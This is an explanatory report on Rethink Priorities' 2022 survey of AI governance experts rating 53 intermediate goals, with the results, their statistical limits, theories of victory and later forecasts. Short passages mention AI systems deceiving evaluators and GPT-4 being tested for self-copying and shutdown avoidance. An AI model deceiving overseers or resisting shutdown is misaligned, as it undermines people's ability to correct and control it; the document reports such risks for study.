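# Rethink Priorities' survey of AI governance experts on intermediate goals

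## Why the survey was run, whom it asked and what it asked them

In October and November 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for large funders and other organisations, surveyed people who knew about longtermist AI governance. People in this field work on the norms, policies and institutions around AI because of how that work could affect the long-term future. Much of their work aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Michael Aird and Max Räuker announced the report in March 2023. Their questionnaire centred on a list of 53 "intermediate goals" that a large funder might spend money on.

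Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined an intermediate goal for respondents as one that is more specific than a high-level aim, such as reducing the risk of an existential accident with AI, but less specific than a particular intervention. It gave two comparable goals from global health and development: developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and raising literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa. The vaccine goal leaves open which laboratory to fund and which vaccine to develop, but it is far more specific than "improve health". In AI governance, better monitoring of the world's large compute clusters is about as specific. A compute cluster is a large group of connected AI chips, of the kind that companies use to train their most capable models.

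### A shortage of clearly good goals

The survey grew out of a difficulty that Luke Muehlhauser described in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He ran AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). He wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, but he found it hard to name intermediate goals that would clearly do so.

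One of Muehlhauser's examples was regulation. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or they might increase them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Another example was speeding up AI. Faster economic growth might make politics less zero-sum, but faster progress would leave less time to develop and test safeguards. In both cases, Muehlhauser was unsure whether a grantee could succeed. He also did not know whether success would be good or bad in the long run, which he called "sign uncertainty".

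He illustrates why this matters to a funder with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero.

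A goal can look good on balance and still go unfunded, because Open Philanthropy set a minimum for the benefit it hoped to get per dollar. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm often put it below that minimum, and that he encountered this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants for technical work on making AI systems behave as intended. In 2020 he had no concrete list of goals to offer. His grants went largely to research on which goals were worth pursuing, the few goals he had come to favour, training and advice for governments and companies, and building up the field.

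Several months later he was no more comfortable. He had by then spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported very little consensus on which goals did more good than harm. He thought the field lacked what he called strategic clarity, which meant knowing which goals are worth pursuing and which would do harm. He thought a funder could act without agreement among experts, but that agreement and clarity probably went together, which is why a survey of opinion is useful. If it shows that informed people agree on a goal more than anyone had realised, a funder has some reason to be less afraid of it.

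### The commission and the respondents

Aird and Räuker presented their survey as one effort to increase strategic clarity, and cited Muehlhauser on the lack of it. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project, and Rethink Priorities, reviewing its year in November 2022, described the survey as "co-developed with Luke Muehlhauser". Open Philanthropy had funded Rethink Priorities' AI governance research since July 2021, starting with a $612,185 contract for research that it expected to help inform its own grantmaking strategy. A later grant added $2,728,319 over two years. Neither grant description mentions the survey, so it is not clear which money paid for it.

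Muehlhauser thus stated the problem, helped to develop the questions and worked for the organisation most likely to use the answers. One benefit is that the questions match a decision somebody had to make. It also means that the list of goals came from people close to the funder. Aird said that he and the others who developed the survey came up with the 53 goals themselves. They also hoped for other readers, including policymakers, researchers, people at AI companies and people new to the field.

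They sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), Aird said that some of the group worked professionally on existential risk from AI, while others had a different focus but knew a good deal about the subject. He thought they had spent several hours each on average, and he called the result a "semi expert survey", to the extent that the field has experts.

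In the same interview, Aird agreed that roughly 100 people were working on the governance side of existential risk from AI, and estimated that about 300 were working on the technical side. If he was right, many of the 229 invitations must have gone to people who were not full-time governance specialists, and the survey received about as many replies as there were specialists. The announcement does not break down respondents by employer, country or profession.

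### Five sets of questions

The survey asked respondents for:

1. their "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan they would propose for how humanity could manage transformative AI so that good outcomes last;
2. how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 intermediate goals;
3. any other intermediate goals they would suggest;
4. how high they believed the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to be;
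5. when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

On the third of these, Aird said that the survey had an open question at the start as well as at the end. Respondents could therefore suggest their own ideas before the survey's list could influence them.

The first two items belong to a three-layer scheme that Aird described on Hear This Idea. The top layer consists of theories of victory, the second of the intermediate goals each theory needs, and the third of the concrete actions that would achieve each goal. For example, if the theory of victory is an international treaty regime that stops unsafe AI development, one intermediate goal would be the technical ability to tell where AI chips are and perhaps to limit their use. The actions would include approaching particular companies and agencies with specific requests.

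A single goal can help one plan and hurt another. Aird's example was the export controls that the United States placed on chips for China in October 2022. They probably help a plan in which the United States and its allies lead, because they keep a larger share of AI research and development in those countries. They probably hurt a plan that depends on agreement with China, because they raise tension, although he could also see them giving the United States more leverage in a negotiation. This is one source of sign uncertainty, because people who expect the same effects from a policy can still disagree about whether it is good if they are counting on different plans.

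The survey asked each respondent for their theory of victory, but it did not ask anyone to rate the goals on the assumption that a particular theory was right. Each rating is therefore an overall judgment that reflects whatever mix of plans the respondent had in mind.

### What a rating measures

As Aird recalled the wording, respondents rated how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. The ratings therefore concern a particular funder spending at least $25 million on each goal, and are not a ranking of goals by how much they would reduce existential risk.

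The sum matters because a vital goal can still be a poor use of another $25 million, for example if others are already funding it or if it has plenty of money but too few skilled staff. Aird warned listeners who were choosing a career about this, because extra money and an extra person can be worth quite different amounts to the same goal.

The authors named Open Philanthropy as the spender because of its size and because they hoped it would use the results. Respondents were supposed to imagine it acting about as sensibly as it usually did, but not to defer to it by assuming that a goal must be good if Open Philanthropy had picked it. Aird thought respondents probably believed that many other people could do a lot of harm by pursuing the same goals. A high rating therefore indicates support for a careful, well-funded attempt at the goal, but not for just anyone pursuing it.

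Answers ran from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral. Aird described 1, 2 and 3 as a little, moderately and very excited. The negative half of the scale makes the survey relevant to Muehlhauser's problem because respondents could use it to report that the money would do harm, which they could not have done on a scale from "useless" to "very useful". An answer of 0 is ambiguous, since a respondent might give it to a goal they think would change nothing or to one they think has equal chances of great benefit and great damage.

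Respondents also rated the robustness of each answer, from very low to very high, meaning how unlikely it was that a fair amount of further research or debate would change it. Aird stressed that this was meant in a practical sense, so a respondent who felt uncertain in some theoretical way but doubted that any study would change their answer should report high robustness. The question can distinguish the two zero ratings above only if the second respondent thinks research could settle which way the goal would turn out.

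Robustness is also different from agreement, which the authors could measure separately from how much ratings differed between people. Two respondents might be completely confident in ratings of 3 and −3, while a hundred might all answer 1 and expect to change their minds.

### What the authors left off the list

The survey's 53 goals were chosen to be fairly concrete things on which a funder could plausibly spend money. The list excluded field-building, by which Aird meant making the community of people with relevant expertise larger, more expert and better connected. It also left out general research on what the future of AI will be like, and included only a couple of goals that resembled forecasting. Aird explained on Hear This Idea that some of this work was very important, but so obviously important that there was less to learn from asking about it. Its absence from the results does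 not reflect a low opinion of it, and Open Philanthropy was already funding field-building and research into AI's future in 2020 while it waited for clearer goals.

The authors also dropped most of the goals they thought were bad. They kept some that they expected to score poorly, partly to check that expectation. Aird said some people were already pursuing such goals in the belief that they reduced existential risk, and he also wanted to be able to show them that the community in general disagreed. He added that this would not prove the community right, but that those people ought to stop and think. Because respondents never saw most of the bad ideas, the share of the 53 goals that did well is weak evidence of how easy it is to find a good one.

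### Timing and release

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Aird believed that almost all the survey responses came in after that. Respondents could therefore take the controls into account, and the subject was probably fresh in their minds. By his account the responses came before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of this kind of work. They also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and the wide public debate about AI that followed.

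Aird and Räuker announced the report on 17 March 2023 in a post that described the questions but gave none of the answers. Readers had to request access to a shared folder to see a summary of the results. Aird and Räuker expected to approve every request, and expected readers to follow the policy in a section called "About sharing information from this report". Two days later, a reader asked why the findings were not in the post, and another replied that the reasons were in the report (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*).

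Aird answered in July. He confirmed that the section on sharing tried to explain the decision, and said that he had approved all requests, generally within 24 hours. He had now opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people he could share it with individually. The sharing policy still applied. The copies of the announcement on LessWrong and on the think tank's own site still include the old instruction to request access. Aird had meanwhile discussed many of the main results on the podcast, where he encouraged listeners to open the report and look at the spread of answers.

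## How respondents rated the 53 goals

On Hear This Idea, Aird named five goals that came out near the top:

- better security and monitoring of very large compute clusters around the world;
- wider belief, among people at the top AI companies in democracies, that advanced AI poses massive threats;
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips;
- better coordination among those companies;
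- lower odds of conflict between great powers.

He did not give average ratings or an exact order, so the order of the list does not show which goals were rated higher. He also thought every goal in the survey had plausible and significant downsides. Respondents who rated one of these five highly therefore expected it to do more good than harm, but did not necessarily consider it safe.

### Clusters and chips

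Training a leading model is cheapest on chips that sit close together, so large clusters are a natural place to look for dangerous AI development. If two governments agreed to limit such development, each would want to check that the other was complying, which would be hard without knowing where the other's clusters were and what ran on them. Security also matters because someone who broke into a cluster could copy a finished model and would not be bound by the agreement.

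Aird compared this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors can track a particular radioactive material. AI chips are harder to track because they resemble the chips in laptops and phones. Security features in the chips could help. Some would make a chip harder to hack, and others would let somebody outside a data centre find out where a chip is and how its owner is using it. Aird also mentioned rules requiring chip sellers to check who their customers are, as banks must. In 2023 he saw no great problem with buyers reselling chips, but a treaty would be hard to enforce if nobody knew who had them.

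Much of the benefit thus depends on a treaty or other regime that does not exist yet. Aird pointed out that monitoring tools would be useful both to a regime led by the United States and to one that many countries set up together, which may help explain why people who favoured different plans rated them well.

Aird doubted that the enthusiasm was due to the export controls of October 2022, which had recently drawn attention to chips. He recalled that fairly senior AI strategy people at a closed conference in September 2022 already felt that the field needed to work on compute. His recollection is some evidence that the enthusiasm was not a passing fashion, though the people at that conference may well have been among those who answered the survey.

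The United States has come closest to legislating on this with the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. In early December 2026, the bill was still under consideration for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the Senate Banking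 Committee chair had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

People disagree about whether chipmakers can do what the bill asks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that staff at Nvidia, a chipmaker and member of the association, told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

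Even if it passes, the act would achieve only part of what respondents rated. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not apply to the large American clusters. It also concerns a chip's location, and a chip in a permitted place can still be used to train a dangerous model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, endorses the bill mainly because of smuggling, and cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

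The act also would not spend public money on chip security, which is the goal described in the survey. Britain has started to do so through the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which includes a new £18 million research programme on hardware security within a package worth more than £1.1 billion. The programme's stated concerns, such as flaws in how chips protect memory, relate to hacking and do not include remote monitoring.

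Confirming the ratings would require evidence that a tracking law makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A bill's progress through committee does not provide that evidence, because Congress could pass a law that works exactly as intended without reducing the risk.

### Belief and coordination inside the companies

The argument for spreading concern among people at top AI companies is that they are more likely to take care if they know that what they are building is dangerous. The argument against is that warning people about a powerful technology can also make them want it. Aird was less worried about this at the leading companies, whose staff already knew a lot about the subject, than with governments or successful entrepreneurs in other fields, who might make very large moves once they noticed it. He was still surprised by how much respondents liked advocacy inside companies and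 governments, because the field had long regarded it as very risky.

Coordination would begin with the companies understanding each other's views, talking regularly and having some minimal trust. From there they might agree on best practices, which a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could turn into an industry standard. A government could eventually make it compulsory. Aird started with the companies because governments find it hard to regulate a technology that moves this fast. Policy takes time, and the people who understand the technology can earn far more in industry.

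Aird said that coordination matters only for what it makes possible, and he saw two obstacles to it. First, antitrust law might treat an agreement not to race as collusion, although he stressed that he was not a lawyer. Second, he thought the companies did not fully accept the argument about risk. If so, the two goals depend on each other, since companies that do not believe in the danger have little reason to coordinate against it.

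Belief has become much more visible since then. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). It later listed 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories see a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because they volunteered to sign, we can't tell from the list what share of staff agree, but the concern is hard to dismiss when heads of research share it.

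The same letter is less encouraging about coordination. Its signatories write that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They made this request jointly as individuals, and it commits no company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

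### War between great powers

A government that understands the danger from AI has a selfish reason to be careful, because an accident would hurt its own people too. Aird worried that war weakens this reason, since a government that fears defeat may start a crash programme and cut corners it would never cut in peacetime. His example was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Some of its scientists discussed whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the project went ahead. The fear proved unfounded, but Aird doubted the United States would have taken such a risk in normal conditions.

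He thought that reducing the odds of great power conflict was fairly certain to be good, but that extra effort would probably achieve little, since so many people already want peace and it is so hard to bring about. This makes the high rating a little puzzling, as the $5 million a year in the question is tiny compared with what governments spend on diplomacy and defence. Perhaps respondents knew of neglected work that this sum could pay for, or perhaps some of them simply rated how much they wanted peace.

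Relations between the United States and China remain tense. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) describes House and Senate proposals on Taiwan, AI and supply chains as part of a widening effort to counter Beijing. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office posted, reports that the bill that may introduce chip tracking may also include two measures against sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Passing the bill could therefore help with monitoring chips but make it harder to avoid conflict, which is another of the goals.

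### The rest of the top fifteen, and the bottom

Aird placed eight more goals in roughly the top 15:

- more US or UK government spending on AI safety research, for example on making systems reliable and on interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model;
- publication norms under which researchers do not always publish everything at once;
- better education on AI safety, especially at universities and perhaps in secondary schools;
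- improvements to the AI Incident Database, which records harmful events involving AI;
- more measurement of the safety, security, ethics and social impact of AI;
- greater liability for companies whose AI products cause harm;
- more US or UK government spending on cybersecurity research;
- joint research on AI safety between leading democracies.

He explained few of these, but the reasoning behind some is fairly clear. Liability gives a company a financial motive to prevent harm. Slower publication makes it harder for a careless developer to copy a dangerous advance. The survey's wording on cybersecurity did not distinguish defence from attack, and a couple of respondents wrote in to ask that the money go to defence.

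At the other end of the ratings, respondents disliked more US or UK government spending on AI research in general. The authors had expected this goal, among others, to score poorly, although Aird could see how such spending might do good.

Three of the 13 goals he placed near the top also involve spending by the same two governments, on chip security, safety research and cybersecurity. Respondents evidently objected to public spending that would make AI more capable without making it safer, rather than to public spending on AI in general. This fits the worry about speeding up AI that Open Philanthropy raised in 2020.

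Many of the unpopular goals would similarly speed up AI. Others just seemed irrelevant to existential risk. Respondents should rate irrelevant goals at about 0 and harmful ones below 0, so a low rank alone doesn't show whether funding a goal would only waste money or make things worse.

### How much people disagreed, and how sure they were

Aird put the standard deviation of the excitement ratings, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, at about 1.3 points. The standard deviation would have been 2 if respondents had picked among the seven possible answers at random, and 3 if half had answered −3 and half 3. Aird took 1.3 as a sign of reasonable consensus and compared it to the difference between neutral and a little excited.

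That comparison slightly understates the disagreement, because two people can be on opposite sides of the average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two respondents picked at random would differ by about 1.5 points on a typical goal. On the same assumption, even if a goal were fairly popular, with an average rating of 1, about 13 of the 107 respondents would have given it a negative rating, meaning they thought that funding it would do harm.

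Robustness ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, so a typical respondent was quite open to changing their mind. Aird said that some goals scored lower only because the survey had described them vaguely. A clearer definition might raise robustness for those goals without any new evidence.

A goal's average rating doesn't show how firmly respondents hold their views. Suppose, for example, that half the respondents rate a treaty goal at 2, the other half rate it at −2, and nearly all of them report high robustness. Suppose also that everyone rates a forecasting goal at −1, 0 or 1, in a balanced way, and reports very low robustness. Both goals average 0. A new study would probably change few minds about the treaty goal, on which the two sides may be counting on different plans for managing AI. But one good study might change everyone's rating of the forecasting goal, because nobody has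 a settled view of it.

Apart from the survey, Aird's impression was that people in the field disagree rather more than 1.3 points suggests. He thought most of them would accept that accidents and misuse are both plausibly serious risks, but would differ a lot on how serious each is and on which theories of victory deserve attention. This could be consistent with the ratings, since people can agree that somebody should monitor large clusters while disagreeing about who should do it.

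### How precise the ranking is

The number of respondents also limits how precise the averages are. Suppose all 107 people rated two goals, with averages of 1.6 and 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for each. The standard error of each average would be 1.3 ÷ √107, or about 0.126, giving a 95% margin of error of about ±0.25 points (1.96 × 0.126). The first average could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.35 to 1.85, and the second from 1.15 to 1.65.

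Because the same people rated both goals, the better test uses the difference between each person's two ratings. The margin of error on the average difference is about ±0.35 points if the two ratings are uncorrelated, and about ±0.25 if they have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that people who like one goal tend to like the other. The gap of 0.2 is smaller than either margin, so it could easily be due to chance in who replied.

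Nearly half of the people invited responded (107 of 229), which is a large share of a small field. If the respondents were a random sample of those invited, the margin of error on a single average would shrink to about ±0.18. But people decided for themselves whether to answer, and no formula corrects for that.

With 53 goals in one list, goals ranked next to each other are bound to have similar average ratings. If the averages ran evenly from −1 to 2, each goal would be about 0.06 points from the next, and a margin of 0.25 would cover about four places in either direction. Individual respondents' rankings would vary much more. Aird guessed that quite a few people would rank the first-place goal twelfth, or the twelfth-place goal first. The distinction between the five goals he singled out and the other eight is therefore not very reliable. The preference for spending on safety research over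 spending on AI research in general is much more reliable, because those two goals came out near opposite ends of the list.

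## What respondents wrote and forecast in their own terms

Ratings of a fixed list of goals can't reveal a promising goal that the list leaves out, however many respondents favour it. A fixed list also makes it easy to agree with everything. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 safety practices for companies trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at nearly everything). A majority agreed with each practice except one, but this doesn't show which practices the experts would have suggested themselves.

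Open questions help with both problems because respondents have to come up with an answer and take the trouble to write it down. But an omission is very weak evidence of what a respondent thinks. Someone who never mentions export controls may strongly support them or may have been thinking about something else.

### Five theories of victory

On Hear This Idea, Aird described five theories of victory that many people in the field seem to favour. Some came from the survey and others he knew from elsewhere. He didn't say how many respondents proposed each one, and he said they were in no particular order. He guessed that most people in the field would find most of the five plausible, though some would call certain ones hopeless or reckless to attempt.

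All five plans aim for roughly the same situation, in which everyone who can build or use very powerful AI behaves responsibly, has enough time for the safety work, and knows that they have enough time. The last condition matters because a careful company may still rush if it wrongly suspects that a rival is about to finish. Every plan also needs a great deal of alignment research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their operators intend.

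One plan is an international regime that monitors AI development and enforces limits on it. Aird compared this with nuclear weapons, where the International Atomic Energy Agency and a collection of treaties have slowed the spread of weapons and helped with arms control. He imagined several interlocking institutions for AI rather than a single agency. He thought this plan was less likely to be a major success than one led by companies, but he was unsure. A treaty among many governments takes years to set up, and adding staff later can't make up for a late start, so he wanted some people to begin immediately and be ready to stop a few years later if the prospects had worsened.

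The United States and its allies could instead use their geopolitical influence to stop unsafe development. They could control exports of chips, use satellites to look for large projects, and restrict the publication of new algorithms, much as governments once kept some nuclear physics secret. This approach requires fewer countries to agree, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the country in charge. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with China might win the contest and then build the dangerous system itself. Aird thought American officials would have to understand that AI could "blow up in your face" no matter who controlled it.

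A third possibility is that enough of the leading companies put safety first, coordinate, and turn their practices into industry standards and eventually law. Companies can change faster than treaties can, so Aird thought this plan would be easier to rush at a late stage. But until the standards become law, a reckless competitor can ignore what the others have agreed. Governments could also lock in the wrong rules by stepping in before the companies have worked out what the rules should be. Raising alarm in government, as the American plan requires, could therefore harm the company-led plan.

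In another theory, a single company builds a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that does what its operators intend and is only just capable enough to end the most dangerous period. It would be no more capable than that because a more capable system is more dangerous and may be harder to align. People often call its use a "pivotal act", and a standard example is destroying the world's AI chips with tiny robots. Aird disliked the phrase and thought such examples needlessly aggressive. The system might do alignment research, or help negotiate the international regime that people had failed to set up without it. The obvious weakness is that everyone would depend on one company getting the alignment right.

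Finally, humanity might muddle through with many overlapping measures and no single plan. Aird compared this to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, but with no hole that goes through the whole stack. If five safeguards each stop half of all dangerous events and fail independently, about 3% (0.5⁵) of those events get past all five. But if the same events defeat every safeguard, half still get through. This is a serious worry with AI, because a system that can deceive one evaluator may well deceive the rest.

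### A stricter test for a theory of victory

Convergence Analysis, a research group where Aird once worked, later developed the idea in an essay that divides a theory of victory into an endgame, the safe state humanity wants to reach, and a strategy for getting there. By this division, the international regime and the American-led coalition have similar endgames but different strategies. The essay describes the same pattern after the Second World War, when Albert Einstein wanted a world government to control nuclear weapons, while Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm and then set up an international authority.

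According to the essay, an endgame should keep existential risk negligible for a very long time and leave humanity free to change course later. A strategy should be plausible and specify what people should do. The whole theory should work in a range of scenarios, such as transformative AI arriving early or late. Muddling through does badly by these criteria because it prescribes so little. The single-company plan has a clear strategy but leaves most of the endgame for later.

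In the essay, "negligible" means an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. This is looser than it sounds, because a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected time of 1,000 years but about a 10% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) within a century.

The essay discusses three candidates of its own:

- a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold, and which needs an unprecedented degree of coordination to last;
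- an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency that stops anyone else from building transformative AI, and which may be impossible to correct if its makers get it wrong;
- defensive acceleration, in which governments and developers favour defensive technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones, although companies have weak incentives to do this and it is often hard to tell the two apart in advance.

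Defensive acceleration has no close equivalent among Aird's five plans, but the leviathan resembles his single-company plan. According to the essay, a leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. This rule leaves out what happens after a moratorium fails. If those probabilities were 30% and 20%, the leviathan wouldn't be worth building under this rule, but the moratorium would fail 80% of the time. If half of those failures ended in catastrophe, trying the moratorium would carry a 40% risk, which is worse than 30%. If only a quarter did, the risk would be 20% and the moratorium would be safer.

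A reader of the essay objected that theories of victory in war come from studying what has failed before, and that there is no such record for AI. The nuclear comparison only partly answers this. As the essay points out, anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it, so AI could spread much faster than nuclear weapons did.

### Goals that respondents proposed

The podcast lost some of Aird's audio as he began to describe the goals that respondents suggested themselves, so the public list is incomplete. Four suggestions survive:

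- setting up and supporting independent organisations to audit AI companies and their models;
- slowing down progress in AI capabilities;
- making it likely that policymakers will make good decisions about risks from AI;
- running foresight exercises and analysing scenarios for how AI will develop and affect society.

Auditing is the most concrete of these. An auditor could test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as deceive people, and whether it would be inclined to. It could also examine the company, including its risk management and whether its board is free to put safety ahead of profit. Aird's example was the Alignment Research Center, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Those tests covered only what the model could do, not its inclinations or OpenAI's conduct. Experts have supported auditing in response to both kinds of question.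 Those whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed overwhelmingly backed independent audits of models when they saw them on a list.

Aird said the respondents' suggestions were typically vaguer than the survey's 53 goals. "Good decisions by policymakers" is vaguer than "More US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips" because it doesn't specify who would act or what they would do. Hardly anyone would oppose good decisions, but people could pursue them by teaching current officials about AI or by helping better-informed people get those officials' jobs, and a respondent might like one approach and fear the other.

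Slowing capabilities is a similarly broad goal. Aird thought it would break down into something like 50 separate actions, including regulation, lower investment and better security against theft. One of them, more cautious publication, was already on the survey's list and did well there. The open answer suggests that some people may have liked it because it could slow capabilities. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is narrower because it concerns only the means to slow down.

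In answers to open questions, respondents also brought up foresight exercises, which the survey had mostly left off its list. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, Aird wrote that events since the survey might make some of its omissions look odd.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Respondents put a 50% chance on transformative AI arriving by roughly 2042. Aird, who reported the figure, did not explain how he and Räuker had combined the individual answers. His own date was about 2040. He contrasted these dates with one of about 2060 from a large survey of mainstream machine learning researchers. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to work on its risks.

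In April and May 2026, a broader panel of experts gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

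The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, which the panel dated to 2050 and 2065, so the overall 50% date would be about 2057. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

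Even so, 2042 and 2057 are not forecasts of the same thing. The panel's definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Another of the panel's questions is closer to the survey's. It asked how AI's impact in 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, and experts on average gave these probabilities:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Example of a comparable change | Probability |
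|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% |

The chance by 2040 is 35% if only the last two rows count as transformative, and 70% if AI on a par with electricity also counts. The respondents' 50% by 2042 falls between these, so the two groups may disagree much less than their headline dates suggest.

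Both groups' dates now look late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Professional-level forecasters with strong records on geopolitics had done worse. Progress also nearly matched a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel within weeks. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR credited an Anthropic model with 3.1 hours.

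Much shorter forecasts have since appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution.

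These are the views of six people who had changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of the speed-up they now infer below 4%. But their mistake was to underestimate the speed-up. If they are even roughly right now, respondents in 2022 pictured far more time than the world has. That would weaken the treaty plan most, because a treaty takes a long time to put in place.

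### The missing estimate of existential risk

Rethink Priorities' public announcement gives no figure for the respondents' estimates of existential risk from AI. On the podcast, Aird gave a personal estimate of about 25% over the next hundred years. He said he had not thought about it much and had based it mostly on other people's views.

His explanation of the number shows why the respondents' figure would need careful reading too. Some of his 25% came from the possibility that disaster is already almost unavoidable, for example because alignment is extremely hard, and much of the other 75% from the possibility that things will go well almost whatever people do. Somebody else might also answer 25% but think the outcome is wide open and that good work could halve the risk. The two would give the same answer but disagree about how much a funder could achieve.

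In making his estimate, Aird also assumed that many people would work on the problem. He thought humanity would probably be okay, but only because he expected that work to happen, and he expected disaster without it.

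## What the results can and cannot decide for funders and researchers

### Who has used the survey

People seem to have used the survey mostly to learn about the field. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, Aird wrote that two training programmes for people entering AI governance or related work had put the report on their reading lists. He recommended it as a "201 level" overview, for readers who already know the basics. Another commenter, who was exploring the field, valued the goals and responses as a collection of ideas and felt more strongly after reading them that there was a lot to work on.

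In *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023), AI Impacts placed the survey fourth of seven. It praised the survey for its question, which it thought was perhaps the most important in AI strategy, though it wrote the same about the questions behind two other entries. It also wrote that attitudes to funding are direct evidence of how funders could help, but it did not discuss any particular rating.

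A list of forum posts that link to Rethink Priorities' announcement has 20 entries, all from 2023 and some duplicates. Nearly half are reading lists, newsletters or job adverts. The most interesting is *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* by Muehlhauser (2023), whose difficulty had prompted the survey. In it, he named policies that he tentatively favoured.

About seven of Muehlhauser's 12 proposals resemble goals that Aird placed near the top of the ratings. Muehlhauser wanted security features on advanced chips, chip tracking with licences for big clusters, funding for alignment research and for defensive information security, an antitrust exemption for safety work, incident reporting, and clearer liability. He had also come to suspect that general government funding for AI research does harm, which fits respondents' views.

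Muehlhauser cites the survey only once, in a footnote, as further reading, so it may not deserve credit for this. He had helped develop the survey, and he wrote that none of the 12 ideas were his own. He and the respondents may have got their ideas from the same people.

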